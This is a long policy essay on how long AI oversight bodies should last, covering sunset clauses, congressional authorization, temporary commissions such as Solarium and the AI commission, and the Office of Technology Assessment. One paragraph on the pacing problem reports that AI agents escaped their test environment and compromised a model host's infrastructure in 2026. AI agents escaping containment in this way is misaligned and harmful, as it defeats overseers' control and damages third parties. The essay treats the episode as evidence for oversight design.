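# Should AI Oversight Bodies Expire, Persist or Revise Themselves?

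## What decides how long an oversight body lasts

Oversight bodies for AI are public institutions that advise on, test, investigate or regulate AI systems. Whoever creates one must decide how long it should exist, and there are four main options. A temporary commission studies a question, reports by a deadline and dissolves. A body with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A permanent agency has no end date in its founding law, although lawmakers can still abolish or defund it. A self-revising body also has no end date, but it must review its rules on a schedule or after a particular event, and it can change them.

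### One testing office, four designs

The rows below describe a hypothetical office of sixty engineers who test new AI models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. The staff, budget and tests are the same in every row, and only the clause about duration changes.

| Design | Who must act for the office to continue | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary commission: dissolves after its report | Lawmakers, who must pass a new law to extend or replace it | The office closes and testing stops; the report remains |
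| Sunset clause: ends after three years unless renewed | Lawmakers, who must pass a renewal before the date | The office loses its legal authority and closes |
| Permanent agency: no end date | Nobody, apart from the lawmakers who vote its yearly budget | The office goes on testing under its original law |
| Self-revising body: no end date, yearly revision of its rules | Nobody for the office itself, apart from the yearly budget; its own staff must revise the rules | The office stays open with last year's rules |

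An office that skips the yearly revision described in the last row faces no consequence unless the founding law sets one. For instance, lawmakers could make the old rules lapse or let a court order the review.

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ in form only in what happens if lawmakers do nothing, since lawmakers can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. He also gives a simple way to value the difference. Suppose an office produces a benefit v each year, and people multiply a benefit's value by δ, a number below one, for each year they must wait for it. An office that runs for ever is then worth v + δv + δ²v + …, which sums to v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the total is 10v. An office that closes after three years is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v. This comparison assumes that lawmakers neither repeal the permanent office nor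 renew the temporary one. If they were certain to renew the temporary office every time, the two would be worth the same, so how much an end date matters depends on how likely lawmakers are to do nothing.

### What exactly expires

People often say an agency has expired when only something narrower has ended, such as its funding or one of its powers. At least five things could each have an end date: the testing office itself, its powers (such as demanding access to an unreleased model), the rules it writes under those powers, its funding, and its members' terms.

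Congress has put end dates on several of these. The Federal Energy Administration, a US regulator of the 1970s, was itself due to expire on 30 June 1976. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, enacted in 1994, lapsed after ten years, and in that case a prohibition ended while the agencies that had enforced it carried on. The choice of target seems to matter. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, compared US states and associated end dates on agencies with more consistent economic gains than end dates on rules, though the size of the gains varied a good deal between states. (Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, a policy group.)

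The US Constitution sets no expiry date for the army, but it limits army appropriations to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist* 26, arguing that lawmakers would have to vote again, in front of their constituents, on whether to keep an army at all.

The end of members' terms can also stop a body from working, just as a sunset clause can. If the testing office had a board of five and needed three votes for any decision, three vacancies would halt it even with its statute and budget intact. Replacing members can be slow. According to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), the Senate had 302 nominees in its main civilian category between January and the end of August 2026, and 116 of them were still unconfirmed at the end of that period. Some founding laws reduce this danger by letting members stay until they are replaced.

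### Permission and money in the US Congress

Congress normally authorizes a body in one law and funds it in another. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress, defines an authorization as a provision that sets out the government's authority to act. It can establish or continue an agency and specify its duties. An authorization can be permanent or have a sunset, but it supplies no money by itself. An appropriation lets the agency spend money from the Treasury, usually for one year.

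The rules of the House of Representatives forbid appropriations for purposes that no law has authorized. Any member can object by raising a point of order, and the chair then strikes the item from the bill. But the rule governs only House procedure, and the House can waive it. The Senate's version is looser and mainly restricts amendments by individual senators. Once an appropriation for an unauthorized programme becomes law, it is valid, and the programme may lawfully continue until the money runs out, unless Congress has shown that it meant the programme to end.

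Congress often funds programs whose authorizations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorizations that expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress still appropriated $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the Federal Election Commission had gone 35 years without a current authorization, and that NASA, whose authorization lapsed in 2013, was receiving nearly $19 billion a year.

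The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes the law that creates an agency from an authorization of appropriations, which gives the committees that write spending bills guidance on how much money to provide. Its 1,447 cases are authorizations of appropriations, so they do not show that sunset clauses are ineffective. If a law founded the imagined testing office and authorized $50 million a year for it through 2029, only the guidance on its funding would expire in 2029. The office itself would not close unless lawmakers had also written that it terminates.

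The opposite mismatch can also occur, when an agency has permission to run a programme but no money for it. Congress may fund an authorized programme at a lower level or not at all, and the agency generally cannot move money from its other accounts to cover the shortfall. The agency's legal duties remain, because courts do not treat a mere shortage of money as a repeal. In 1995 Congress closed its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, by withdrawing its funding without repealing its statute. In autumn 2025 funding temporarily ran out across much of the government, causing what Mediaite, in *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025), called the longest shutdown in US history. Agencies sent staff home although their founding laws were still in force.

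### Statute, executive order or departmental decision

How long a body lasts also depends on who can end it. If Congress founded the testing office by statute, only another statute can abolish it. If a president founded it by executive order, the next president can close it, because a president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. If a department head set it up under general powers, a successor can rename, redirect or close it. In 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without a vote of Congress.

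Bodies without a statute also have a weaker claim to funding. Saturno notes that under House rules, an executive order does not by itself authorize an appropriation. Defenders of the appropriation have to show that the order derives from a statute.

In March 2025 President Trump tested how much protection a statute gives. The White House's *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025) is an executive order aimed at a list of government bodies, beginning with the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service. It directed them to eliminate every component and function that no statute required, as far as the law allowed. Work that a statute did require was to shrink to the legal minimum. A founding statute, in other words, kept a function alive on paper without guaranteeing staff to perform it well. A law that told the testing office to "test frontier models" would leave far more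 room for such a reduction than one that specified which models, how often and with what published results. ("Frontier models" are the most capable general AI models of their time.)

The quicker ways to set up a body also limit what it can do. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, compared three places to put an AI regulator. A new standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory, but would cost a lot and take time to build. An office inside an existing department could use that department's powers, but might inherit its narrow outlook. A unit in the Executive Office of the President could not regulate directly.

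### Why inaction is the usual outcome

Defaults matter in the US Congress because they are hard to override. A bill has to clear committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these points, which political scientists call vetogates. *Vetogates and American Public Law* (Eskridge, 2015) concludes that this makes statutes hard to enact and, once enacted, hard to repeal. The Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, adds another obstacle. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* describes it as a fourth veto, which usually means that each major party has a veto.

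Members of Congress introduced 6,128 measures in the first eight months of 2026, and 34 public bills became law, by the Congressional Record's count. Many of those measures were resolutions never meant to become law, or bills that their sponsors did not expect to pass, so the ratio overstates the difficulty of passing something leaders care about. It still gives a fair idea of the competition for attention that a renewal bill would face. Congress acts more readily when the procedure has fewer steps. Of the 72 public laws that the National Archives' *119th Congress* lists for the previous year's session, 22 did nothing but cancel a single agency rule, under a special procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature.

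For the testing office, the end date therefore decides which side needs the votes. Under a sunset clause, opponents win if they can block renewal at one stage of the legislative process until the date passes, while with no end date, supporters win if they can block repeal at one stage. Members of the First Congress raised this issue when they debated an end date for a tax on imports. Some thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Gersen adds that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight it in the second year, since waiting takes less effort.

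Temporary laws can be hard to end because the people who benefit from them organise to keep them. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traced a public subsidy that lawmakers adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem. It grew in scope and size until repeal became exceedingly difficult. Permanence also has a drawback that the table above does not show, because an office that continues by default continues under an ageing law. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, argue that Congress so rarely updates old statutes that agencies have to stretch them to cover problems the original lawmakers never considered. They want Congress to resume renewing regulatory laws regularly, with sunset clauses as an incentive in some fields, but they accept that in others compulsory renewal may do more harm than good.

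All this describes the United States. A government with a secure majority in a single-chamber parliament can extend or abolish an office in weeks, and the wording of the original clause constrains such a government much less.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Lawmakers usually have to choose one of these designs when they know least about the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that little is known early on because a young technology is still changing, and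 its effects appear only after people deploy it widely and come to rely on it.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping a range of technical options so that society does not depend on one, and deliberately managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could prevent big mistakes even when people lacked knowledge of the particular technology. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce this programme to monitoring and a continual search for errors.

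His first remedy applies directly to how long a body should last. Gersen reaches a similar view about legislation: temporary laws do better where the initial judgment is likely to be wrong, and permanent laws where it is likely to be right. But an end date corrects only the institution. If the testing office closes in year three, after companies have built their products on untested models, closing it does not make those products easier to change.

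Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. A standard example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US provision that barred any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that very many substances, including natural foods, contain traces of something carcinogenic at high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not relax the rule for pesticide residues until 1996. The agencies had kept up with the science well enough, but they had no power to change the rule.

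AI makes both halves of Collingridge's dilemma harder. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. In an essay presented by LawAI (2026), the news page of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build institutions and legal powers now but hold back from heavy regulation until they know more. They think AI could transform society within ten years, and that competent institutions take years to build. Their argument relies on the ten-year estimate, which they do not defend in the essay. If the estimate is far too short, the case for starting early weakens but does not disappear, because institutions would take just as long to build.

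The pacing problem has also become easier to see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed, within a few weeks of one another, serious failures to contain AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mackenzie Arnold of the institute said the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". A three-year sunset clause, or even a yearly revision, is slow compared with that.

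Calendar dates are therefore awkward for AI, and some lawyers would rather tie the law to events. A working paper described by LawAI proposes a rule on exporting risky models. It would take effect only after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool can identify the models the rule covers, with error rates of no more than about 1 percent and a cost of at most $10,000 per check. The paper concedes that nothing in its sample text obliges the Secretary to make this finding, so a government that dislikes regulation could postpone the rule for years by doing nothing.

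## Temporary commissions that report and dissolve

Lawmakers who do not yet know how to regulate something often appoint a temporary commission to study it first. In *Designing Congressional Commissions*, Straus (2022) lists the usual jobs of a commission as giving advice, investigating a problem or event, and proposing a change in policy. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama (2011) defines a commission more strictly, as a temporary panel of at least two people, including at least one private citizen, that has only informal power to advise and no more than four years to produce a final report.

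### From mandate to dissolution

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to devise a strategy against serious cyberattacks, shows the usual sequence. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) describes it from the inside. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that now houses the commission's successor project, so its account is a friendly one.)

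The founding law set the commission's goals and its membership: four members of Congress, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Its two co-chairs hired an executive director, who hired the staff, partly by borrowing people from federal agencies. The staff conducted more than 300 interviews and tested rival strategies in a table-top exercise. In March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations, having already drafted more than 250 pages of legislation to carry out 54 of them. Its members then promoted the report at more than 80 events. The mandate from Congress ended in December 2021, according to CSC 2.0's *Mission and History*.

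Neither Congress nor the president has a general duty to adopt a commission's proposals, so commissions depend on persuasion.

They can also lose a large part of their short terms to setup. Mark Montgomery, Solarium's executive director, told FDD that a surprising number of commissions spend 12 to 18 months on hiring, offices and computer networks, work that should take two months.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an advisory committee ends two years after its creation unless someone acts to keep it, according to the text on the government's GovInfo site. The president or agency official who set up a committee can renew it, and the committee must then file a new charter. If Congress set it up, the founding law can fix a different lifetime. The two-year limit is much weaker than a sunset clause that only lawmakers can extend, because an official can renew a committee without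 a vote. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon panel that dates from 1956, continued for decades through such renewals.

### What three commissions left behind

In 1972 Americans learned that researchers from the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in Black men in Alabama for forty years without treating them. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a permanent federal regulator for experiments on people. In 1974 Congress settled on a temporary body instead, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its eleven members worked until 1978 and wrote separate reports on research with fetuses, prisoners, children and other groups.

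The commission's best-known product is the Belmont Report, which the government published in the Federal Register in April 1979, after the commission had closed. It sets out three principles and ties each to a practice. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice requires a fair choice of subjects, so that the burdens do not fall on whoever is easiest to recruit.

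The commission had an advantage that most lack, because its founding law obliged the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to publish each recommendation within 60 days and then, within 180 days, to decide whether to act on it and give public reasons for any refusal. The department drew on the commission's work when it rewrote its research regulations in 1981. In 1991, more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those rules, known as the "Common Rule". Institutional review boards, the committees at universities and hospitals that examine studies before they begin, apply it today.

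Britain faced a comparable gap after 1978, when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born and no statute covered human embryos in laboratories. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It reported in 1984 and recommended a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research. It also proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation for keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory. Some members formally dissented on embryo research.

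Parliament then took six years to legislate. In 1985 a private member's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote but ran out of time. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 wrote the 14-day limit into law and created a permanent regulator, which began licensing in 1991 and still exists.

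The closest precedent for AI had a less certain result. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, in the same defence act that created Solarium. A briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), describes a broad mandate, from the risks of military AI under international law to ethics and standards for sharing data. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission. Its final report came out in March 2021, and its *Appendices and Blueprints* added draft legislation and a table of recommended funding. The executive director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months left to help carry out the easier recommendations. For the larger ones, it could only hope that the White House and Congress would act. The commission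 closed in October 2021.

It is unclear how much of the commission's advice became law. According to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, a newsletter's summary of a Wired article, over 190 laws included the commission's recommendations in 2021 alone. That cannot be right, because the Congress that sat from January 2021 passed fewer than a hundred laws in total by the end of the year. The figure may count provisions or individual recommendations, but without a total for comparison, it does not show what share Congress enacted.

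With Schmidt's backing, Bajraktari and several others on the commission's staff moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank whose memo on where to put an AI regulator was cited earlier. James Lewis, a cybersecurity specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), saw a pattern in this. "You have a commission, you turn yourself into a think tank," he said in CyberScoop's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission pushed some major policies into law*.

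The two bioethics inquiries had greater effect than the AI commission, and the work of each was taken over by a lasting institution with legal duties. A think tank can keep people and ideas together, but it has no legal power to license a laboratory or halt a study.

### How often commissions change policy

Famous commissions are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count in 1975. According to Tama, Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions and found that Congress or the executive branch acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. This test is generous because a commission that makes fifty proposals passes if the government acts on one important proposal.

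Tama's study covers all 51 national security commissions that reported from the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 through 2006. He built two measures of a commission's impact and tested statistically which features were associated with impact, controlling for other variables. He then examined eight commissions on terrorism in detail. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of scholarly reviews of his book.

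Tama found three features associated with greater impact: a crisis that prompted the commission, creation by the executive branch, and a narrow mandate. According to FDD's summary of his results, commissions prompted by a crisis saw about half of their recommendations implemented on average, while those without one saw around 31 percent fully adopted. Tama's explanation is that a disaster or scandal makes the existing policy unpopular, and a report from a respected bipartisan panel gives politicians something specific to agree on. Presidents can appoint a panel faster than Congress can, so a presidential panel is more likely to report before interest fades. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to reach unanimous conclusions.

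President George W. Bush appointed the commission on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction under pressure in February 2004, an election year, and many commentators expected a whitewash. Bush told agencies to report their plans for each of the commission's 74 proposals to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, who met with them repeatedly and pressed them. The FBI gained a national security branch, although its director had opposed the idea. Officials told Tama that this and a similar change at the Justice Department would not have happened without the commission's report.

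Sometimes a commission's proposals are adopted only after a later crisis. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman drafted legislation based on the commission's main proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) quotes a congressional aide who thought the department would not exist without the commission. But a crisis is not always enough. According to the same article, the Kerner Commission's report on racial inequality, which followed the Detroit riots of 1967, sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy.

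Tama counts a commission as successful if the government adopts its proposals, whether or not they do any good. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, considers this a rather low standard. He points out that a commission on the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa counts as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, yet it did not change how Americans saw the terrorist threat before 2001. Crises also bring reform without any commission. Tama's interviews help to separate the two effects, but officials' recollections are weak evidence of what would have happened without a commission. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a narrower set of twelve major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 2001 attacks. Most agreed on what needed reform, but agencies did little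 about it. Tama replies that most of these panels were not prompted by a crisis, and that he too expects such panels to fail.

Tama and Zegart both studied national security, where reforms seldom affect most households directly. Tama thinks the 2010 commission on the federal deficit failed to get its proposals adopted quickly partly because they included spending cuts and tax increases, which would have affected most households directly. AI rules that raise companies' costs or affect people's jobs could meet similar resistance.

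In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), Zegart argued that presidents use commissions for much more than looking busy and avoiding blame, and sorted them by intended audience. Some address the public, to build support for something the president already wants. Others are meant to give officials facts or ideas that the government lacks. A third group brings together the parties to a dispute so that they can negotiate a compromise. An AI commission could serve any of these purposes, and only the second depends mainly on technical knowledge.

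*Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, treats commissions as a way for governments to avoid blame and manage political risk after critical events, but one they avoid when handing a question to experts looks riskier than keeping it. Bush wanted the commission on Iraq's weapons to relieve political pressure, but reforms still followed, which suggests that a commission can be useful even when the motive for it is bad.

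### Focus, deadlines and no institution to defend

Supporters of temporary commissions say that they concentrate on one question, must finish by a date and have no organisation of their own to protect. The claim about focus has the best support, since Tama found that narrow mandates were associated with more reform. But a temporary commission can also have a broad mandate. Solarium covered diplomacy, military force, the cyber workforce and much else. CSIS's *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* criticised its "long laundry list" of recommendations, modelled on the 9/11 Commission's, and urged policymakers to ignore those about imaginary catastrophes.

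A deadline helps only if members respect it. The commission investigating the financial crisis was due to report in December 2010, but a majority of its members refused to meet the statutory deadline, according to the Hoover Institution. Lawmakers have few ways to penalize a commission that is about to dissolve.

Independence is harder to judge. A commission can recommend that an agency lose powers or staff, which the agency itself would rarely propose, and the FBI case shows that such advice can prevail. James Baker, a former secretary of state who co-chaired a commission on the Iraq war, told Tama that it helped to appoint "has-beens" because they had no political axe to grind. People at the height of their careers may have interests of their own. The AI commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, which stood to gain if the government bought more AI. Their technical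 knowledge was a good reason to appoint them, but their advice on government spending warrants some caution.

Members have a strong incentive to agree, because a unanimous report carries more weight. More than two-thirds of the commissions that Tama studied were unanimous. But the desire for unanimity can lead members to leave out disputed issues. Samantha Ravich, a Solarium commissioner, said that when members could not agree on an issue, they asked whether including it was worth a minority opinion that outsiders could exploit. A commission on AI might leave out a disputed question, such as whether the government should be able to stop a training run, for the same reason.

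### Who follows up

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* notes that critics commonly complain that commissions are expensive, that Congress uses them to avoid hard decisions, and that their findings are mostly ignored. The political scientist Daniel Byman compared them to bees: "They sting once and then die." Once a commission's staff have left, nobody is responsible for asking agencies what they did with its recommendations.

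Some commissions have tried to solve this by continuing in another form. After the 9/11 Commission dissolved, its members used private money to publish "report cards" on the government's progress. Congress extended Solarium's life and, in the defence act for 2021, ordered it to review each year how far the government had carried out its recommendations. When the mandate ended, CSC 2.0, a privately funded project at FDD with the same director, took over the work and has continued to publish the yearly review. Montgomery told CyberScoop that, in hindsight, a commission needs longer to track implementation.

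*2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) gives the status of the original 82 recommendations in each of five years. "Implemented" means a law, an executive order or some other definite action has put the recommendation into effect. "Nearing" includes recommendations that the government has partly carried out.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing | On track | Limited progress | Significant barriers |
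|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The record improved steadily for four years, through both preparation and luck. The pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, and Montgomery recalled that lawmakers who needed material for the annual defence bill found Solarium's text ready to use. The main result was a new National Cyber Director in the White House.

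In 2025 the share of fully implemented recommendations fell by about twelve percentage points, or ten of the 82 recommendations. Ma and Montgomery partly blame budget and staff cuts. For example, one of the original proposals was to strengthen a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats and give it a firm legal basis, but in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that the centre would close. The yearly review showed the reversal, but the reviewers had no power to prevent it.

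The figures also depend on what counts as implemented. FDD contrasts the 31 percent average for commissions without a crisis with Solarium's 58 percent after two years, but only the 58 percent includes partial implementation. Counting only full implementation, Solarium stood at 30.5 percent after two years and 35.4 percent after five, close to the average (although Tama and the Solarium team may not judge "full" in the same way). FDD's memo also says that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented" after five years, roughly double the proportion in the review of the same month. Ma and Montgomery write that more than three-quarters of the longer list of 116, which includes proposals from later papers, are complete or nearly so, but their own chart adds up to 68 percent.

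Solarium's former staff grade their own recommendations, so they have some reason to be generous. They still reported the fall, which is a point in favour of the exercise. Lewis doubts that a long follow-up is always worthwhile. He thought the 9/11 Commission spent too long pursuing every recommendation, and that doing so can dilute what a commission achieves after it formally ends. A follow-up phase could avoid this by tracking a few priorities and dropping proposals that events have overtaken.

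The most important objection for AI is that a temporary commission cannot respond to models released after it closes, and even a well-run follow-up phase does not solve this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the AI commission closed. The commission could no longer examine the model, ask the company for data or amend its report. A government could appoint a new commission for each generation of models, but if setting one up takes a year or more, the commission would often start work after the next model was out. In cybersecurity, the US government instead created a standing Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate successive incidents.

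The human subjects commission had the same limitation, but it mattered less because review boards across the country reviewed later experiments under rules that drew on the commission's principles. A temporary AI commission could likewise propose what developers must test, who should see the results and when a model is too dangerous to release. Somebody else would have to run the tests and would need staff who understood them.

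Solarium's members wanted Congress to have more of that expertise permanently, and one of their 82 recommendations was to re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress still has not done so. It relies on two other research offices, an arrangement Ma and Montgomery call inadequate.

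## The Office of Technology Assessment and the loss of expertise

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for congressional committees from 1974 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Its founding law set no end date. Its closure is a good test of the argument that when a government closes an expert body, it loses knowledge it cannot quickly replace.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

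In the 1960s Congress had to vote on missile defences, a supersonic airliner and a fast-growing research budget, and most of its technical advice came from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, wanted lawmakers to learn about a technology's side effects, especially on the environment, early enough to act on them. His subcommittee called this "technology assessment".

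Industry critics called technology assessment "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to predict how a technology would affect them. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the bill survived because its sponsors shifted their emphasis from managing technology to giving Congress information independent of the president. Some members still asked why Congress's auditors or its research service could not do the job more cheaply, and their successors asked the same question in 1995.

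The House debated the bill in February 1972. As drafted, it let the president appoint four members of the office's board, and Representative Jack Brooks calculated that the president would in effect control seven of the eleven votes. The House gave all the board seats to members of Congress instead and passed the bill 256 to 118. Democrats supported it 180 to 39, while Republicans narrowly opposed it, 79 to 76. President Nixon signed it that October.

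Under the final law, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other even when one controlled Congress. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate.

### How the office made an assessment

Any committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request a study, but ordinary members could not. According to *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's history of the office in The New Atlantis, the staff also required the committee's senior minority member to agree, and the board had to approve each study before work began.

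A small staff team then recruited an advisory panel with people from different sides of the issue, held workshops, hired contractors for specialised work and asked outsiders for critical reviews. The office consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year across all its projects. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years. It set out several policy options, with the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair said that only the first assessment made recommendations, which the office came to regard as a mistake.

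In 1983, for example, a committee asked whether polygraphs worked. The staff reviewed the existing research and ran no experiments. They found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen personnel. In criminal investigations, polygraphs detected deception better than chance, but with considerable error rates. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, in large part because of these findings, according to Keiper.

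The analysts also stayed available after a report came out. When Congress was debating changes to clean air law in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked them how particular provisions would affect particular states. One senator called the analysts "shared staff".

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts the office's output at about 750 products, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, around 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from the mid-1980s, and contractors brought the total to about 200. Many of the reports dealt with obscure subjects, and their effect on legislation is hard to trace, partly because a good report sometimes led Congress not to act.

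### Neutrality as a way to survive

In its first years the office let board members place their own aides on its staff. In 1977 critics accused Senator Edward Kennedy, then the board's chairman, of running the office for his own purposes, which he denied. Russell Peterson, the second director, ended the patronage. When a senator threatened to halve the office's budget, Peterson replied that he "would rather have half the budget and a credible organization".

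Peterson also wanted the office to look further ahead, and drew up a list of priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs on the board thought this would delay the studies they wanted, and Peterson left after less than a year and a half. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' questions and stayed for 14 years.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained this caution in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). A president's science adviser serves one person and has good reason to support the president's policies, whereas OTA served many members of Congress who disagreed with one another, any of whom might turn against it. Bimber therefore saw its neutrality as a strategy for survival. The menu of options was part of that strategy, because members of both parties could use the same report without OTA taking a side.

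The strategy was hardest to follow when the facts favoured one side. In 1984 the office published a background paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, who wrote it, thought the chance of the shield working as advertised was too remote to be a basis for national policy. Two fuller studies, in 1985 and 1988, were also discouraging. Many Republicans concluded that the office was partisan. Blair, who worked there at the time, says the dispute was technical. The plan's supporters would have disliked the finding however the office reached it, but the office had skipped its usual advisory panel for the 1984 paper, which made the accusation of partisanship easier to believe.

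Neutrality also hurt the office in normal times. It "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way", Bimber wrote, so few members could credit it with a victory. Shortly before the closure, Kunkle wrote that a Republican Congress would probably close the office if it took a more assertive role, but that it looked like a second research service if it only supplied information on request.

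### The charges against it

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut its spending. The office's critics said it duplicated other agencies, worked too slowly, cost too much and leaned to the left.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work. He said that Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) already had scientific staff. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts or extra duties. The later record mostly supports Inouye, since for many years neither agency produced anything comparable to OTA's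 work.

The complaint about speed had more merit. Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Former staff answered that they worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which Congress would face repeatedly. That was true of drug prices, which had worried committees for more than thirty years when the office studied the industry's costs in 1993. But a late report was little help to a committee that had to finish a bill soon. The office also offered briefings and shorter papers, but the full reports that were its main product took a long time.

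Cost was the weakest argument against the office. Keiper reports that a typical project cost about half a million dollars, and that Congress saved several hundred million by using the options in one 1994 report on new computers for the Social Security Administration. GAO had already found problems with the computer plan, so the office deserves only part of the credit, but even a tenth of the saving would have paid for the report many times over.

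Bias is harder to dismiss. Some former employees told Keiper that 80 to 90 percent of their colleagues were Democrats, and one thought a preference for government action had crept into many reports. An evenly split board could stop one party from choosing all the topics but could do less about assumptions most analysts shared. But Democrats had complained about the office's reports on deregulation, and some of its opponents praised its work. In April 1995 David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for closing the office while telling Congress that it did "good work and useful work". Packard also said it had done a good job.

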